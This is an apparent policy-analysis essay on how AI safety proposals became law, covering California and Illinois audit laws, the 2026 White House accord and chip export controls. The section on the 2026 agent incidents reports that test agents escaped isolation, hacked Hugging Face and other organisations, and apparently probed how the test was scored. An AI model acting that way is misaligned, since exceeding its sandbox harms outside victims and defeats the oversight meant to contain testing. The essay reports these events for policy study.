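| Funding for research on making models safe, understanding how they work and evaluating them | Partly. The Commerce Department set up a centre that evaluates models. |
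| Funding for research on defensive information security | No new programme aimed at protecting frontier models |
| Antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety | No. Winter and Bullock were still recommending one in April 2026. |
| Incident reporting | Yes, in California and New York |
| Clearer liability for harm | Partly. California stopped defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. |
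| Means to shut down clusters and training runs quickly | No. S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. |

On a strict count, two of the twelve ideas succeeded, both as state laws. The count rises to eight if partial and abandoned measures are included. Proposals for companies to provide information did better than proposals for required permission or physical controls. Muehlhauser proposed licences for clusters and for models, and in each case the government adopted only the reporting part.

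Even a full match would not show that the list influenced later laws. Muehlhauser wrote that none of the ideas was original to him, and he compared incident reporting to existing rules for aviation and data breaches. Legislators could have taken the idea from either set of rules. The people around him also had other ways to reach officials. His employer funded RAND, which helped with Biden's order, and he sat on Anthropic's board, without pay or shares, before the company proposed its own disclosure law. The list is better evidence of which proposals one group of specialists had available in 2023 than of what caused later laws.

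Legislators also adopted measures that Muehlhauser had left out of his twelve ideas. S.B. 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, according to Winter and Bullock. The law also started a planning process for CalCompute, the public computing cloud from S.B. 1047. Muehlhauser had guessed that a national research cloud would be unhelpful because it would speed up AI research and let more people train dangerous models.

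### Did advocates act too early?

In Kingdon's theory, proposals should be ready before a window opens, but the theory does not cover whether advocates should use every window. Leicht argued in December 2024 that AI safety advocates had been too ambitious with a small one. To justify strict rules for systems that did not yet exist, they had to describe vivid dangers. They usually hedged in their own documents, but people remembered the worst scenarios after hurried meetings and press coverage.

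His example is AI-assisted design of pathogens. He writes that some decision-makers came to see this danger as more urgent than the evidence justified, and that advocates lost credibility when later studies suggested the current risk was limited. Rules against future harms are also politically awkward because they immediately create paperwork for companies without noticeably improving anyone's life.

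Leicht would have put more of the effort into building, funding and protecting the AI safety institutes. An institute draws less opposition than a new legal duty. It can also develop expertise and a reputation, which would give its recommendations weight in the next policy window, when the dangers may be easier to demonstrate.

His argument depends on those dangers growing gradually, with some medium-sized harms along the way. He accepts that it is less persuasive if AI capabilities jump suddenly. In that case, the first window might have been the only one, and advocates should have pushed harder.

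Later events also count partly against Leicht's argument. He listed language models that could assist large-scale cyberattacks among the technologies that did not yet exist when the window opened. By April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos had made this danger concrete. Winter and Bullock note that releasing a similarly capable model to the public without warning might have caused significant harm, and would probably have been legal. The people who warned about this in 2023 were early but right. In California, S.B. 1047 created an organised opposition, but it also led to the expert report and to the milder law that Newsom signed. If the campaign had waited for clearer evidence, it might have avoided that opposition, but it might also have had no bill to revise.

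Winter and Bullock share Leicht's interest in institutions but want more legal duties now. They argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation in the short term but spend freely on the ability to regulate well later, a strategy they call "radical optionality". Recruiting scarce experts, arranging secure testing and designing flexible legal powers all take years. Winter and Bullock write that if governments begin only when the risks and benefits are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed". An unprepared government might then panic and regulate too harshly, or burden companies without protecting anyone.

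Winter and Bullock recommend reporting and transparency rules, protection for whistleblowers, better information sharing and more government testing of models. Leicht counts reporting duties among the burdens that make early rules unpopular, while Winter and Bullock consider them so light that governments should adopt them anyway. The industry's mild response to the federal draft rule supports Winter and Bullock. However, the rule did not survive a change of government even though the duty it imposed was light, which supports Leicht.

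People who prefer to leave AI to the market can object that regulators have a bad record with new technologies and will use whatever powers they get. Winter and Bullock largely agree about the record, but reply that governments will not leave a technology with major military uses unregulated forever, so it is better that they regulate it competently. Supporters of licensing object that preparation leaves the public exposed in the meantime. The reply to them is mostly political. Transparency laws have passed, whereas a treaty banning frontier development or a moratorium on data centres has no realistic chance of being adopted soon. This is a reason to support the modest measures, but it does little to answer someone who thinks they are inadequate.

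### Would a warning be enough?

This preparation assumes that officials will want to act once the danger is obvious. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, doubts that they will. A "warning shot" is an event that reveals a danger without causing the worst outcome. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Soares treats Covid-19 as a practice run. In early 2021 he had urged people worried about AI to push for better policy on biological risks, including a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, but by his account the result was "approximately nothing".

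Soares thinks AI will be a harder case than gain-of-function research. Only a few researchers had a strong interest in continuing gain-of-function work, whereas large companies expect to earn fortunes from AI, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe from AI is more abstract. Anyone who expects a warning to help would therefore need to explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence next time. Soares has some sympathy for the answer that the advisers will be older and more senior by then, but he doubts that even senior advisers have much effect.

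Some commenters on Soares's post thought he was generalising from a single failure. One listed cases where governments had acted strongly or sensibly, including their responses to the September 2001 attacks and the Y2K bug, and the Nunn-Lugar programme, which secured weapons in the former Soviet Union. This commenter thought the response to a threat depends partly on whether officials have options available, which is also the argument for preparing proposals in advance. A defender of Soares replied that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

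Another commenter described how President Biden's Build Back Better plan lost about $30 billion for pandemic preparedness. Supporters of the funding had enough connections in the administration to get it onto the agenda, but not enough power to protect it from competing interests. The proposal failed even though it was ready during a crisis and the president was sympathetic, as one would expect if setting the agenda and making the final decision are separate processes.

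Soares may also have judged the test too soon. Campaigners commonly allow six to ten years for a significant reform, according to another comment, which cites an eight-year, $100 million campaign behind the law that lets Medicare negotiate drug prices. In May 2025, five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and suspended it elsewhere until new rules were ready. This is far from a global ban, and it took a change of government, but it means that "approximately nothing" is no longer accurate.

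An ambiguous warning would be harder to use than a pandemic. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* claims that several have already failed because even the experts could not agree on what was happening. Its author responded strongly to ChatGPT, but only after years of thinking about what such a system would imply. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that almost nobody is planning for warning shots, especially ambiguous ones. Planning could include agreeing beforehand on what would count as a warning. Winter and Bullock suggest something similar for law, with "if-then commitments" that take effect only when a specified condition occurs.

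Preparation can help a government that lacks options, staff or information, but it helps much less when a government has all three and prefers a different course. Soares's pandemic example suggests that this second problem is common, though one pandemic is not enough to estimate how common.

### A ready proposal for the wrong problem

A ready proposal may not suit the crisis. Cairney and Zahariadis, following Kingdon, note that people often develop solutions to address a different problem, justify an organisation's work or help someone get elected. Once a problem gets attention, advocates of these solutions have a strong reason to present them as the answer. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed in response to terrorism, allowed investigators to search a home and tell the owner later. Investigators went on to use these searches mostly in drug cases.

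The problem can also change while legislators are working on it. Congress passed major laws to combat the opioid epidemic in 2016 and 2018, with broad public support. 80,000 Hours points out that these laws mainly addressed prescriptions, while illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase in deaths, an increase that continued through 2022. Winter and Bullock cite the older example of a 1992 law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

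They think S.B. 1047 would also have become outdated, because four months after the veto DeepSeek released R1, a model that apparently cost far less to train than the bill's $100 million minimum. A serious accident with such a model could have given the bill's supporters the chance to pass a rule that would not have covered it.

Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers, since an agency can revise a definition faster than a legislature can pass a new bill. Early versions of S.B. 1047 had a more flexible definition. Legislators probably added the fixed cost test to reassure start-ups, which made the bill easier to pass but its definition more likely to become outdated. An expiry date is another safeguard, though legislators can remove it. Congress set several of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but made most of them permanent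 in 2006.

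## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the turn to outside audits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with many steps under little supervision, for instance by writing and running its own programs. Nate Soares had doubted that a warning shot like this would change AI policy much. Within three months of the intrusion, California had two new laws on outside auditors and six companies had signed a safety accord at the White House. But legislators, companies and officials had been working on most of these measures before the intrusion, so the timing alone doesn't establish how much effect it had.

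### A focusing event with a victim

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. In early August, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) mentioned other hacks by AI agents.

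These incidents fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than ChatGPT's release did. The attack was sudden and had an identifiable victim. It also showed that greater harm was possible, since agents that can break into a technology company might also break into a hospital or a bank.

Other parts of the definition fit less well. Later disclosures suggested that such break-ins were not very rare. The public and policymakers also learned about the attack in stages, and the companies had some control over the timing. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report. The detailed investigations came out in late August.

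The delays helped advocates of outside checks, who could point out that the public relied on developers to report their own failures. But the incidents could also have been used to argue for better isolation of test environments, stricter hacking laws, or a pause in training. An annual audit of a company's paperwork might not have caught a badly configured test.

The Trump administration's interest in the safety of frontier models began before the July intrusion, so it can't be credited to the intrusion alone. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, in response to Anthropic's Mythos. President Trump signed an order on voluntary early access on 2 June, after the administration had cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order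 after delay* (2026). On 4 August, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to a framework for these reviews. Fortune reported that officials had spent two months on the framework and did not plan to publish it.

### Clark and Hadfield's regulatory markets

The idea of using private organisations to check AI developers was already more than six years old. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed that governments set the goals of regulation and let licensed private regulators compete to achieve them. Jack Clark was then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield was a legal scholar at the University of Toronto. They first released the paper in December 2019, and Hadfield had set out the general model in a 2017 book.

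Suppose a legislature wants to stop hiring software from discriminating. In a regulatory market, it defines the result it wants without prescribing a method. Companies or non-profits that think they can achieve that result apply for a licence, and the government checks whether their methods work. Employers must then buy the services of a licensed regulator, which writes detailed requirements, monitors its clients and penalises violations. The regulator might build software that samples an employer's hiring decisions. The government audits the private regulators and sets rules for competition between them.

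*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) presents this as an answer to two weaknesses of existing approaches. Governments struggle to turn general legal duties into technical requirements, and when they leave that job to industry, companies make political choices that voters cannot hold them accountable for. A regulatory market leaves those choices to government but pays private organisations to work out the technical methods.

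The proposal also addresses the shortage of experts in government, one of the obstacles to licensing AI models. Clark and Hadfield compare the US National Science Foundation's spending of about $6 billion in 2017 with the $16.5 billion that Google's parent company alone spent on research and development. They expected a market for regulation to attract money and talent that public agencies could not.

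Private regulators might go easy on the companies that pay them. Clark and Hadfield examined failures of mixed public and private oversight in two cases, the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They drew more hopeful lessons from private certification of medical devices and from approved regulators of legal services in Britain. They proposed designing the market to guard against capture and collusion, so the scheme still needs a competent government to supervise the private regulators.

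The idea of outside audits had a longer softening up than compute thresholds did. In January 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who had long wanted to leave AI regulation to industry, called for a market in AI testing companies. Two months later Anthropic, which Clark had co-founded, argued that third-party testing should be central to AI policy, but it wanted industry, government and academia to experiment before anyone set the standards.

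By June 2026, a month before the intrusion, Anthropic was asking for much more. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of a California bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wanted qualified third parties to test every model above a compute threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also wanted the government to be able to block the release of models that failed. An accompanying framework said evaluators should have no financial interest in the developer, see its unredacted risk reports, and be free to publish their disagreements. It also suggested public or pooled funding, which would make evaluators' income depend less on the developer's approval.

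### How S.B. 813 changed

State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's S.B. 813 in February 2025 as a bill about occupational therapy. A month later he replaced its contents with a plan for private AI regulators (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 813*, as amended, 2025).

In that version, the attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Certification was optional, but a developer could use it as a defence against lawsuits for injury or property damage, unless the developer had acted intentionally. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, was a policy entrepreneur with a direct interest in its own proposal. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), Fathom hoped to become one of the certifiers and thought only a handful of organisations would qualify.

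The committee's severe analysis described a company that installs certified software in self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the victim's family could not sue the company or the software's developer. The analysis also warned that certifiers competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards, much the same problem that Clark and Hadfield had studied in credit ratings. McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) added that designating the certifiers could create significant work for the state's Department of Justice.

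McNerney kept changing the bill over the next sixteen months. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a January version with a new state commission, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September.

| Proposal | Role of the private organisation | Role of government | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Hadfield, 2019 | Write and enforce detailed rules | Set the outcomes and license private regulators | Must buy a regulator's services |
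| S.B. 813, March 2025 | Certify models and applications | Attorney general designates certifiers | Optional certification, with a defence against most injury claims |
| S.B. 813, January 2026 | Certify models and applications | A new commission designates certifiers | No clear incentive to take part, according to the trade association TechNet |
| S.B. 813, June 2026 | Assess models against state standards | A commission writes minimum and advanced standards | Voluntary |
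| S.B. 813, as signed | Assess the risks of models | An existing agency designates assessors and identifies standards | Voluntary, though a court may consider an audit as evidence |

Clark and Hadfield proposed creating demand for private regulators by compelling developers to hire them, and Fathom's first bill would have done so by offering developers protection from lawsuits. The signed law does neither. A developer that hires an assessor, which the law calls an "independent verification organization", may gain some public trust and a report it can show in court, but the report does not settle the case. The Judiciary Committee had suggested in 2025 that trust might be enough of a reward.

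The law gives some protection against captive assessors. Assessors can charge market rates, but their pay cannot depend on the result, and they must report each year on their methods and relevant changes in funding. A company can still choose and pay its own assessor, so lenient assessors may attract more business.

At a hearing on 1 July, ten days before the intrusion began, the bill still included a commission with power to write safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also complained that the bill did not say whether the standards had to go through the state's normal rule-making process. By the time the Senate gave its final approval on 30 August, the commission had been removed. This gave the opponents one of their main wishes, which suggests that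 the incidents did not mainly strengthen the bill's supporters.

The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill 31 to 7 and the final version 37 to 0. The incidents may have won over some senators, but the milder text alone could also explain the change.

### Who can audit, and who must be audited

A companion bill, A.B. 1405, is about auditors. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in February 2025, when third-party audits were already attracting interest as a way to build trust in AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The Assembly passed it that June, but a Senate committee held it back on 29 August, as FastDemocracy's *AB 1405* (2025) records. The reason may have been cost, since the responsible agency expected the programme to cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee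 on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

The bill was still in that committee on 1 July 2026, and Newsom signed it ten weeks later. This is perhaps the most plausible effect of the summer's incidents in California, because the bill had been stuck for a year. But McNerney and Bauer-Kahan had agreed to combine their efforts before the intrusion, and the bill would have died when the legislature's two-year session ended, which was about to happen. In Kingdon's terms, the end of a session is a predictable window.

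According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the signed version creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, two years later than Bauer-Kahan first proposed. From then on, only registered auditors can sell or conduct the audits the law covers. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove offenders from the registry. The original bill required a one-year gap between auditing a company and working for it. The final law instead forbids auditors to seek a job with the company during the audit and bars relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The new rules may cover more kinds of conflict of interest, but an auditor could apply for a job at the company soon after finishing the report.

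Neither California law makes a developer hire anyone. CIO Dive points out that businesses could already seek independent testing if they wanted it.

Illinois went further with S.B. 315. The legislature passed it in the spring, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, a few days before the intrusion. Developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law. The auditor gets access to the necessary material, then writes and signs a report that includes any significant violations and conflicts of interest. State officials can read the full report, and the public gets a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

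The weak point is the standard auditors will use. The Illinois law requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but four business associations opposing A.B. 1405 had called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered this a likely reason California had never enacted an audit requirement, although legislators had included one in bills on frontier models, health care and companion chatbots. That explanation relies heavily on opponents who benefit from delay, and Illinois did not wait for a complete set of standards. Still, the concern is real, because Illinois now requires audits before anyone has settled who is qualified to do them. California is working out auditor qualifications but does not require the audits.

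Few other governments have gone as far as Illinois. The EU AI Act does not require third-party evaluations, and a Michigan bill that would require them is far from final approval, according to CSIS.

### Measures against events

Politicians gave several reasons for the California laws. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, quotes the senator as saying that "just this week" people had learned that advanced AI systems and agents "pose real threats to humanity". He did not say which news he meant, but Reuters reported that same week that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. The July intrusion was two months old, so he probably did not mean that. McNerney also credited Newsom's expert panel, but his bill had first proposed private certifiers three months before the panel published its report,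 so the panel can at most have helped an existing plan. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) quotes a statement in which Newsom referred to the "scale and potential consequences" of AI.

The table compares the main measures with the intrusion of 11 to 13 July. "Unclear" means that the public reasons for the measure don't settle the question.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Was the idea older than the intrusion? | Do sources credit the incidents? |
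|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on voluntary early access to models | Yes | No, the order came first |
| 6 July | Illinois S.B. 315, with compulsory annual audits | Yes | No, the law came first |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act, still a bill on 1 December | Yes, its sponsors published a similar plan in June | Unclear |
| 4 August | Unpublished federal framework for reviewing models | Yes, Trump ordered it in June | No, Fortune traces it to the June order |
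| 9 September | California S.B. 813 and A.B. 1405 | Yes, both date from early 2025 | Not by name, though McNerney cited recent threats from agents |
| 12 September onwards | Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments to embedded evaluators | Largely, since Anthropic proposed independent evaluators in June | Unclear |
| 29 September | White House accord, without legal force | Yes, as far as outside audits are concerned | Unclear |
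| 3 December | Deadlines for carrying out the accord | Partly | Not by name, though some of the wording fits |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June discussion draft by the same sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have required large developers to hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year. A federal centre would have set the verifiers' qualifications, reviewed their findings and referred violations for enforcement. The draft was closer to Clark and Hadfield's model than anything that became law, and it too came before the intrusion.

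### Companies that want rules and a president who does not

By September, two leading developers were publicly asking for restraint. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, according to Reuters. Three days later Amodei published an essay on slowing frontier development, and Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. An embedded evaluator could notice a badly isolated test while it was running, which an annual auditor probably could not. But the companies made these promises voluntarily and can withdraw them.

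Trump answered that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. Two weeks later he brought industry leaders to the White House to sign a safety accord.

Clark and Hadfield had argued that a company might want to be regulated because making AI systems safe is expensive and slow. A developer that takes the time alone may lose ground to competitors, and regulation can hold them all to the same pace. A national law could also spare companies from conflicting state rules. TechNet, which opposed S.B. 813 from the beginning, complained that Ohio and Connecticut were developing their own versions of private verification. Leading developers could therefore support audits in Illinois while trade associations fought a voluntary scheme in California, since the associations also represent companies that do not train frontier models but might face such standards later.

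Trump had his own reasons to prefer an accord to a law. His administration had spent more than a year attacking AI regulation, but Mythos and then the agent incidents made it harder to do nothing. An accord let him respond without asking Congress for new powers. Sunak had done something similar with the Bletchley summit, though no comparable incident had preceded it.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September. It calls for internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.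 The accord would then be a first step, but if the commitments stay voluntary, it may help close the policy window, because officials can say they have dealt with the problem.

On 3 December, administration officials and the signatories set dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by that January date to review compliance.

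By the end of December, the companies must also announce a process to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." This wording nearly describes what happened to Hugging Face and is probably the clearest trace of the incidents in any of these measures, although it would also fit Anthropic's breaches or a general fear of hacking.

The congressional elections of 3 November opened another predictable window, because a new Congress meets in January 2027, but Obernolte and Trahan would then have to reintroduce their bill.

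### What the prepared ideas achieved

The 2026 case supports the claim that governments use existing ideas after a shock. Every law in the table existed in draft before July, and the main voluntary commitments drew on existing ideas. But this was a fairly easy test to pass, because "outside audits" is such a broad idea that almost any check on developers would have had a forerunner by 2026.

Preparing proposals in advance did much less to protect their content. Plans to make companies buy regulatory services, let the government block releases, and license verifiers federally had all been written before the intrusion, but none had become law by early December. The proposal that passed in California was optional for companies. Illinois adopted the strongest measure, an audit requirement, with support from two of the companies it would regulate. It did so before the incidents, so an audit requirement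 evidently did not need a shock to pass. The summer's incidents did not lead to a second one.

It is too early to tell whether the audits will improve safety. The accord's first deadlines fall at the end of December, and California does not have to finish its criteria for assessors until 2028. The first audits in Illinois should show whether auditors get enough access to find serious problems and whether the public summaries mention those problems. Dates alone are weak evidence of what caused the September laws. Accounts from the legislators and staff who moved A.B. 1405 out of committee in August, or from the people who negotiated the accord, would be better evidence of what the incidents changed.

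## Testing the theory against rival explanations

Once a law has passed, almost anyone can describe its history in Kingdon's terms. There was a problem, somebody had a solution, politicians were willing, and someone connected the three. If a bill fails, the same person can say one of these was missing. These descriptions only relabel events unless the researcher can say beforehand what the theory rules out.

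### How researchers have used the theory

In 2016, Paul Cairney and Michael Jones examined 41 hand-picked studies from the large literature on multiple streams and found that most engaged with the theory only superficially. In the same year, Jones and other colleagues searched 1,933 works that cited the theory and found 311 that applied it. According to *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (2024), by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, Jones and his colleagues complained that scholars "use the same vocabulary" without sharing definitions. Two case studies can therefore both find an open policy window and mean different things by it, which makes their results hard to combine.

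DeLeo and his co-authors repeated the search for 2014 to 2022 and found 3,459 citing articles. They counted an article as an application only if its abstract said so, which left 334, or just under 10 per cent. More than half of these concerned health or governance. Technology was among the small subjects they grouped under "other", so the theory has rarely been applied in the field closest to AI.

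Defenders of the theory have answered the complaint that its concepts are vague by writing down shared hypotheses. The core hypothesis, as Herweg and colleagues state it, is that agenda change becomes more likely if all three streams are ready, a policy window opens, and a policy entrepreneur succeeds in coupling the streams. DeLeo and colleagues wrote their book as a guide to defining and measuring these concepts consistently.

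This is an improvement, but "more likely" means that no single case can contradict the hypothesis. Testing it requires many cases, including some in which nothing happened. Some of the theory's other assumptions cannot be tested at all. Herweg and colleagues call the independence of the streams a conceptual device, and say that the streams only need to flow as if they were independent. Evidence that one company had shaped all three streams would therefore not count against the theory.

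### Four predictions that could fail

A stricter version of the theory would make falsifiable predictions. The table gives four, which go further than the core hypothesis because they concern adoption as well as the agenda.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| **Readiness:** governments adopt nothing without a ready proposal. | A government adopts a substantial measure whose main mechanism nobody had worked out before the window opened. |
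| **Trigger:** adoption follows a change in the problem stream or the politics stream. | A government adopts a measure although neither stream had changed within a period fixed in advance. |
| **Access:** well-connected entrepreneurs raise the odds of adoption. | Similar proposals succeed equally often with and without such a person. |
| **Closing:** windows close quickly. | The chance of adoption stays high for years without a new trigger. |

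The researcher needs to define the terms of each prediction before looking at the outcome. For example, a proposal might count as ready if a public document had described how it would work and who would enforce it at least six months before adoption. A trigger might count only if it occurred in the year before adoption. These limits are arbitrary, but without them a defender of the theory can always find an older paper or an earlier event that fits.

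Whether compute thresholds pass the readiness test depends on what counts as preparation. They pass if years of work on measuring compute count, but may fail if only public proposals for a legal threshold do. Licensing had no agreed test of safety and failed, as the readiness prediction implies, but a finished proposal might have failed too. Illinois enacted compulsory audits just before the July 2026 intrusion, so the trigger prediction holds there only if some earlier event prompted the law.

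### A hard case: the chip export controls of 2022

On 7 October 2022, nearly eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. Exporters needed a licence, which the department would often refuse. Americans also needed permission to help Chinese factories make advanced chips. The rule covered chips, such as Nvidia's A100, that exceeded limits on both computing performance and how fast they exchange data with other chips.

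This case is hard for the theory to explain because the government took a major step on AI without a disaster, an election or much public interest in the subject. The step was also a form of licensing, applied to hardware instead of models.

The proposal was not new. Jason Matheny, later the head of RAND, founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in 2019 with money from Open Philanthropy. Its researchers mapped the chip supply chain and showed that China depended on the United States and a few allies, especially for manufacturing equipment. In January 2021 Saif Khan of CSET recommended that these countries use export controls to preserve their advantage. Two months later, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment to keep China at least two generations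 behind. In June 2022 CSET researchers reported that they had identified 97 AI chips in the Chinese military's public purchase records, nearly all of them designed by American companies.

The Commerce Department already had the legal authority for chip export controls under a 2018 law, and its staff issued export licences every day. The proposal therefore met the earlier section's checklist for readiness much better than AI licensing did in 2023. The prediction about readiness holds, though it is unclear who proposed the exact limits on chip performance.

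The trigger is harder to identify. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the clearest account of the change in a speech three weeks before the rule. He said the United States had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but now had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible". His account explains the new aim but not why officials adopted it that autumn.

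Several earlier events could count as a change in problems or politics. Biden had taken office 21 months before and brought in new officials. Russia had invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the United States and its allies had responded with controls on chips, among other goods. In July 2022 analysts reported that the Chinese company SMIC was making more advanced chips than many had expected. Having so many candidates is a weakness of the prediction, because a busy field like relations with China nearly always has some recent event that would fit. A one-year limit would exclude Biden's election but not the invasion or the SMIC report. Better evidence would be records in which officials say that one of these events changed their minds.

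The access prediction fits well. Matheny, Khan and their CSET colleague Tarun Chhabra all went to work on technology and national security at the White House in 2021. People who had helped develop the idea, or worked alongside those who had, were close to the decision. But there is no similar proposal from people without such connections to compare this one with, and the president's advisers may have hired these researchers because the advisers already agreed with them.

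The prediction that policy windows close quickly does worst. The Commerce Department tightened the controls in October 2023 and again in December 2024, so the opportunity lasted for more than two years. A defender could plausibly reply that an agency does not need a new window to revise its own rule, but then the prediction applies mainly to the first decision. Later events fit Kingdon better, because policy changed after the personnel did. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which is more powerful than the A100, to approved customers in China.

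### What other theories would expect

**Punctuated equilibrium** is the best-known alternative. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed it in the early 1990s to explain why most policies barely change for years and then a few change enormously. In their account, a small group of officials and interest groups controls policy on a subject while few others pay attention. When outsiders start to see the subject differently, or another institution takes it up, that control can collapse and policy can change a great deal at once.

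Kingdon would expect a long period of softening up before such a change, whereas punctuated equilibrium allows a large change without one. The chip controls were a sharp break with an older approach, as punctuated equilibrium would predict, but they also followed more than two years of published proposals. Compute thresholds are a better case for punctuated equilibrium, because only about five months separated the best-known public proposals from Biden's order. But one sudden change cannot decide between the theories, because Baumgartner and Jones's theory is about the overall pattern of policy changes. In that pattern, very small and very large changes are both more common than in a normal distribution, and AI law is too young to show whether it fits.

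**The advocacy coalition framework**, which Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed in the late 1980s, puts more weight on lasting alliances than Kingdon's theory does, in which participants come and go. People who share basic beliefs about a subject cooperate for a decade or more, and mostly keep the same allies and opponents from one fight to the next. Policy changes when one coalition gains power over another, when events outside the field weaken a coalition, or when its members learn something that changes their views on details.

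This helps explain why the chip controls lasted. Officials and legislators who saw China mainly as a security threat had gained ground in both parties since the late 2010s, and they did not disperse after October 2022. The record on frontier AI is less clear. Leicht thought the fight over S.B. 1047 had left an organised opposition, which is how a lasting coalition might begin. But OpenAI opposed that bill in 2024 and supported the Illinois audit law in 2026. Sabatier's followers could reply that a company can change its position on a bill without changing its basic beliefs, and the two bills were different. A fair test would track the same organisations' positions on a series of bills over about ten years.

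**Instrument constituencies** are groups that form around a policy tool and look for problems to attach it to. Jan-Peter Voß and Arno Simons developed the idea from the history of emissions trading. Economists, consultants, think tanks and businesses promoted emissions trading together, partly because they expected it to work and partly because it would create markets and jobs for people who understood it. A constituency can get its tool adopted even where a different tool would work better.

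Kingdon also thought that solutions often precede problems, so the two accounts overlap. They differ in whether a researcher should follow a single proposal or a tool that is used for many problems. Kingdon's entrepreneur waits for an opportunity to get a particular proposal through, whereas a constituency should keep promoting the same tool as problems change. Export controls fit the second account well. The American government used them against the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 and 2020, against Russia in early 2022 and against China's AI industry that October. It justified the October rule by citing several dangers, including military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. Still, officials may reuse a tool because it works or because the law already allows it, without any organised group promoting it. To show that a constituency exists, a researcher would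 have to find people whose work or income depends on the tool and who coordinate to promote it.

The simplest rival explanation is **industry power**, the idea that governments adopt what large companies want and reject what they oppose. The chip controls are strong evidence against this version. Nvidia warned investors in August 2022 that new licensing rules could affect about $400 million of its sales in a single quarter, and equipment makers also expected large losses. Industry did have some effect afterwards. Nvidia soon designed the A800, a chip for China whose slower connections kept it below one of the limits, and sold it until the Commerce Department closed the gap in 2023.

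A more careful version would look for companies' influence over details and over what never reaches a vote. *Interest groups in multiple streams* notes that these groups can act in the problem and policy streams as well as the politics stream, and that they can promote change or block it. Researchers who look for industry's influence only in the final vote are therefore likely to underestimate it. To avoid treating every industry defeat as evidence of hidden influence, they could record what companies say they want before a bill's first hearing and compare that with the final text.

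### Can the rivals be combined?

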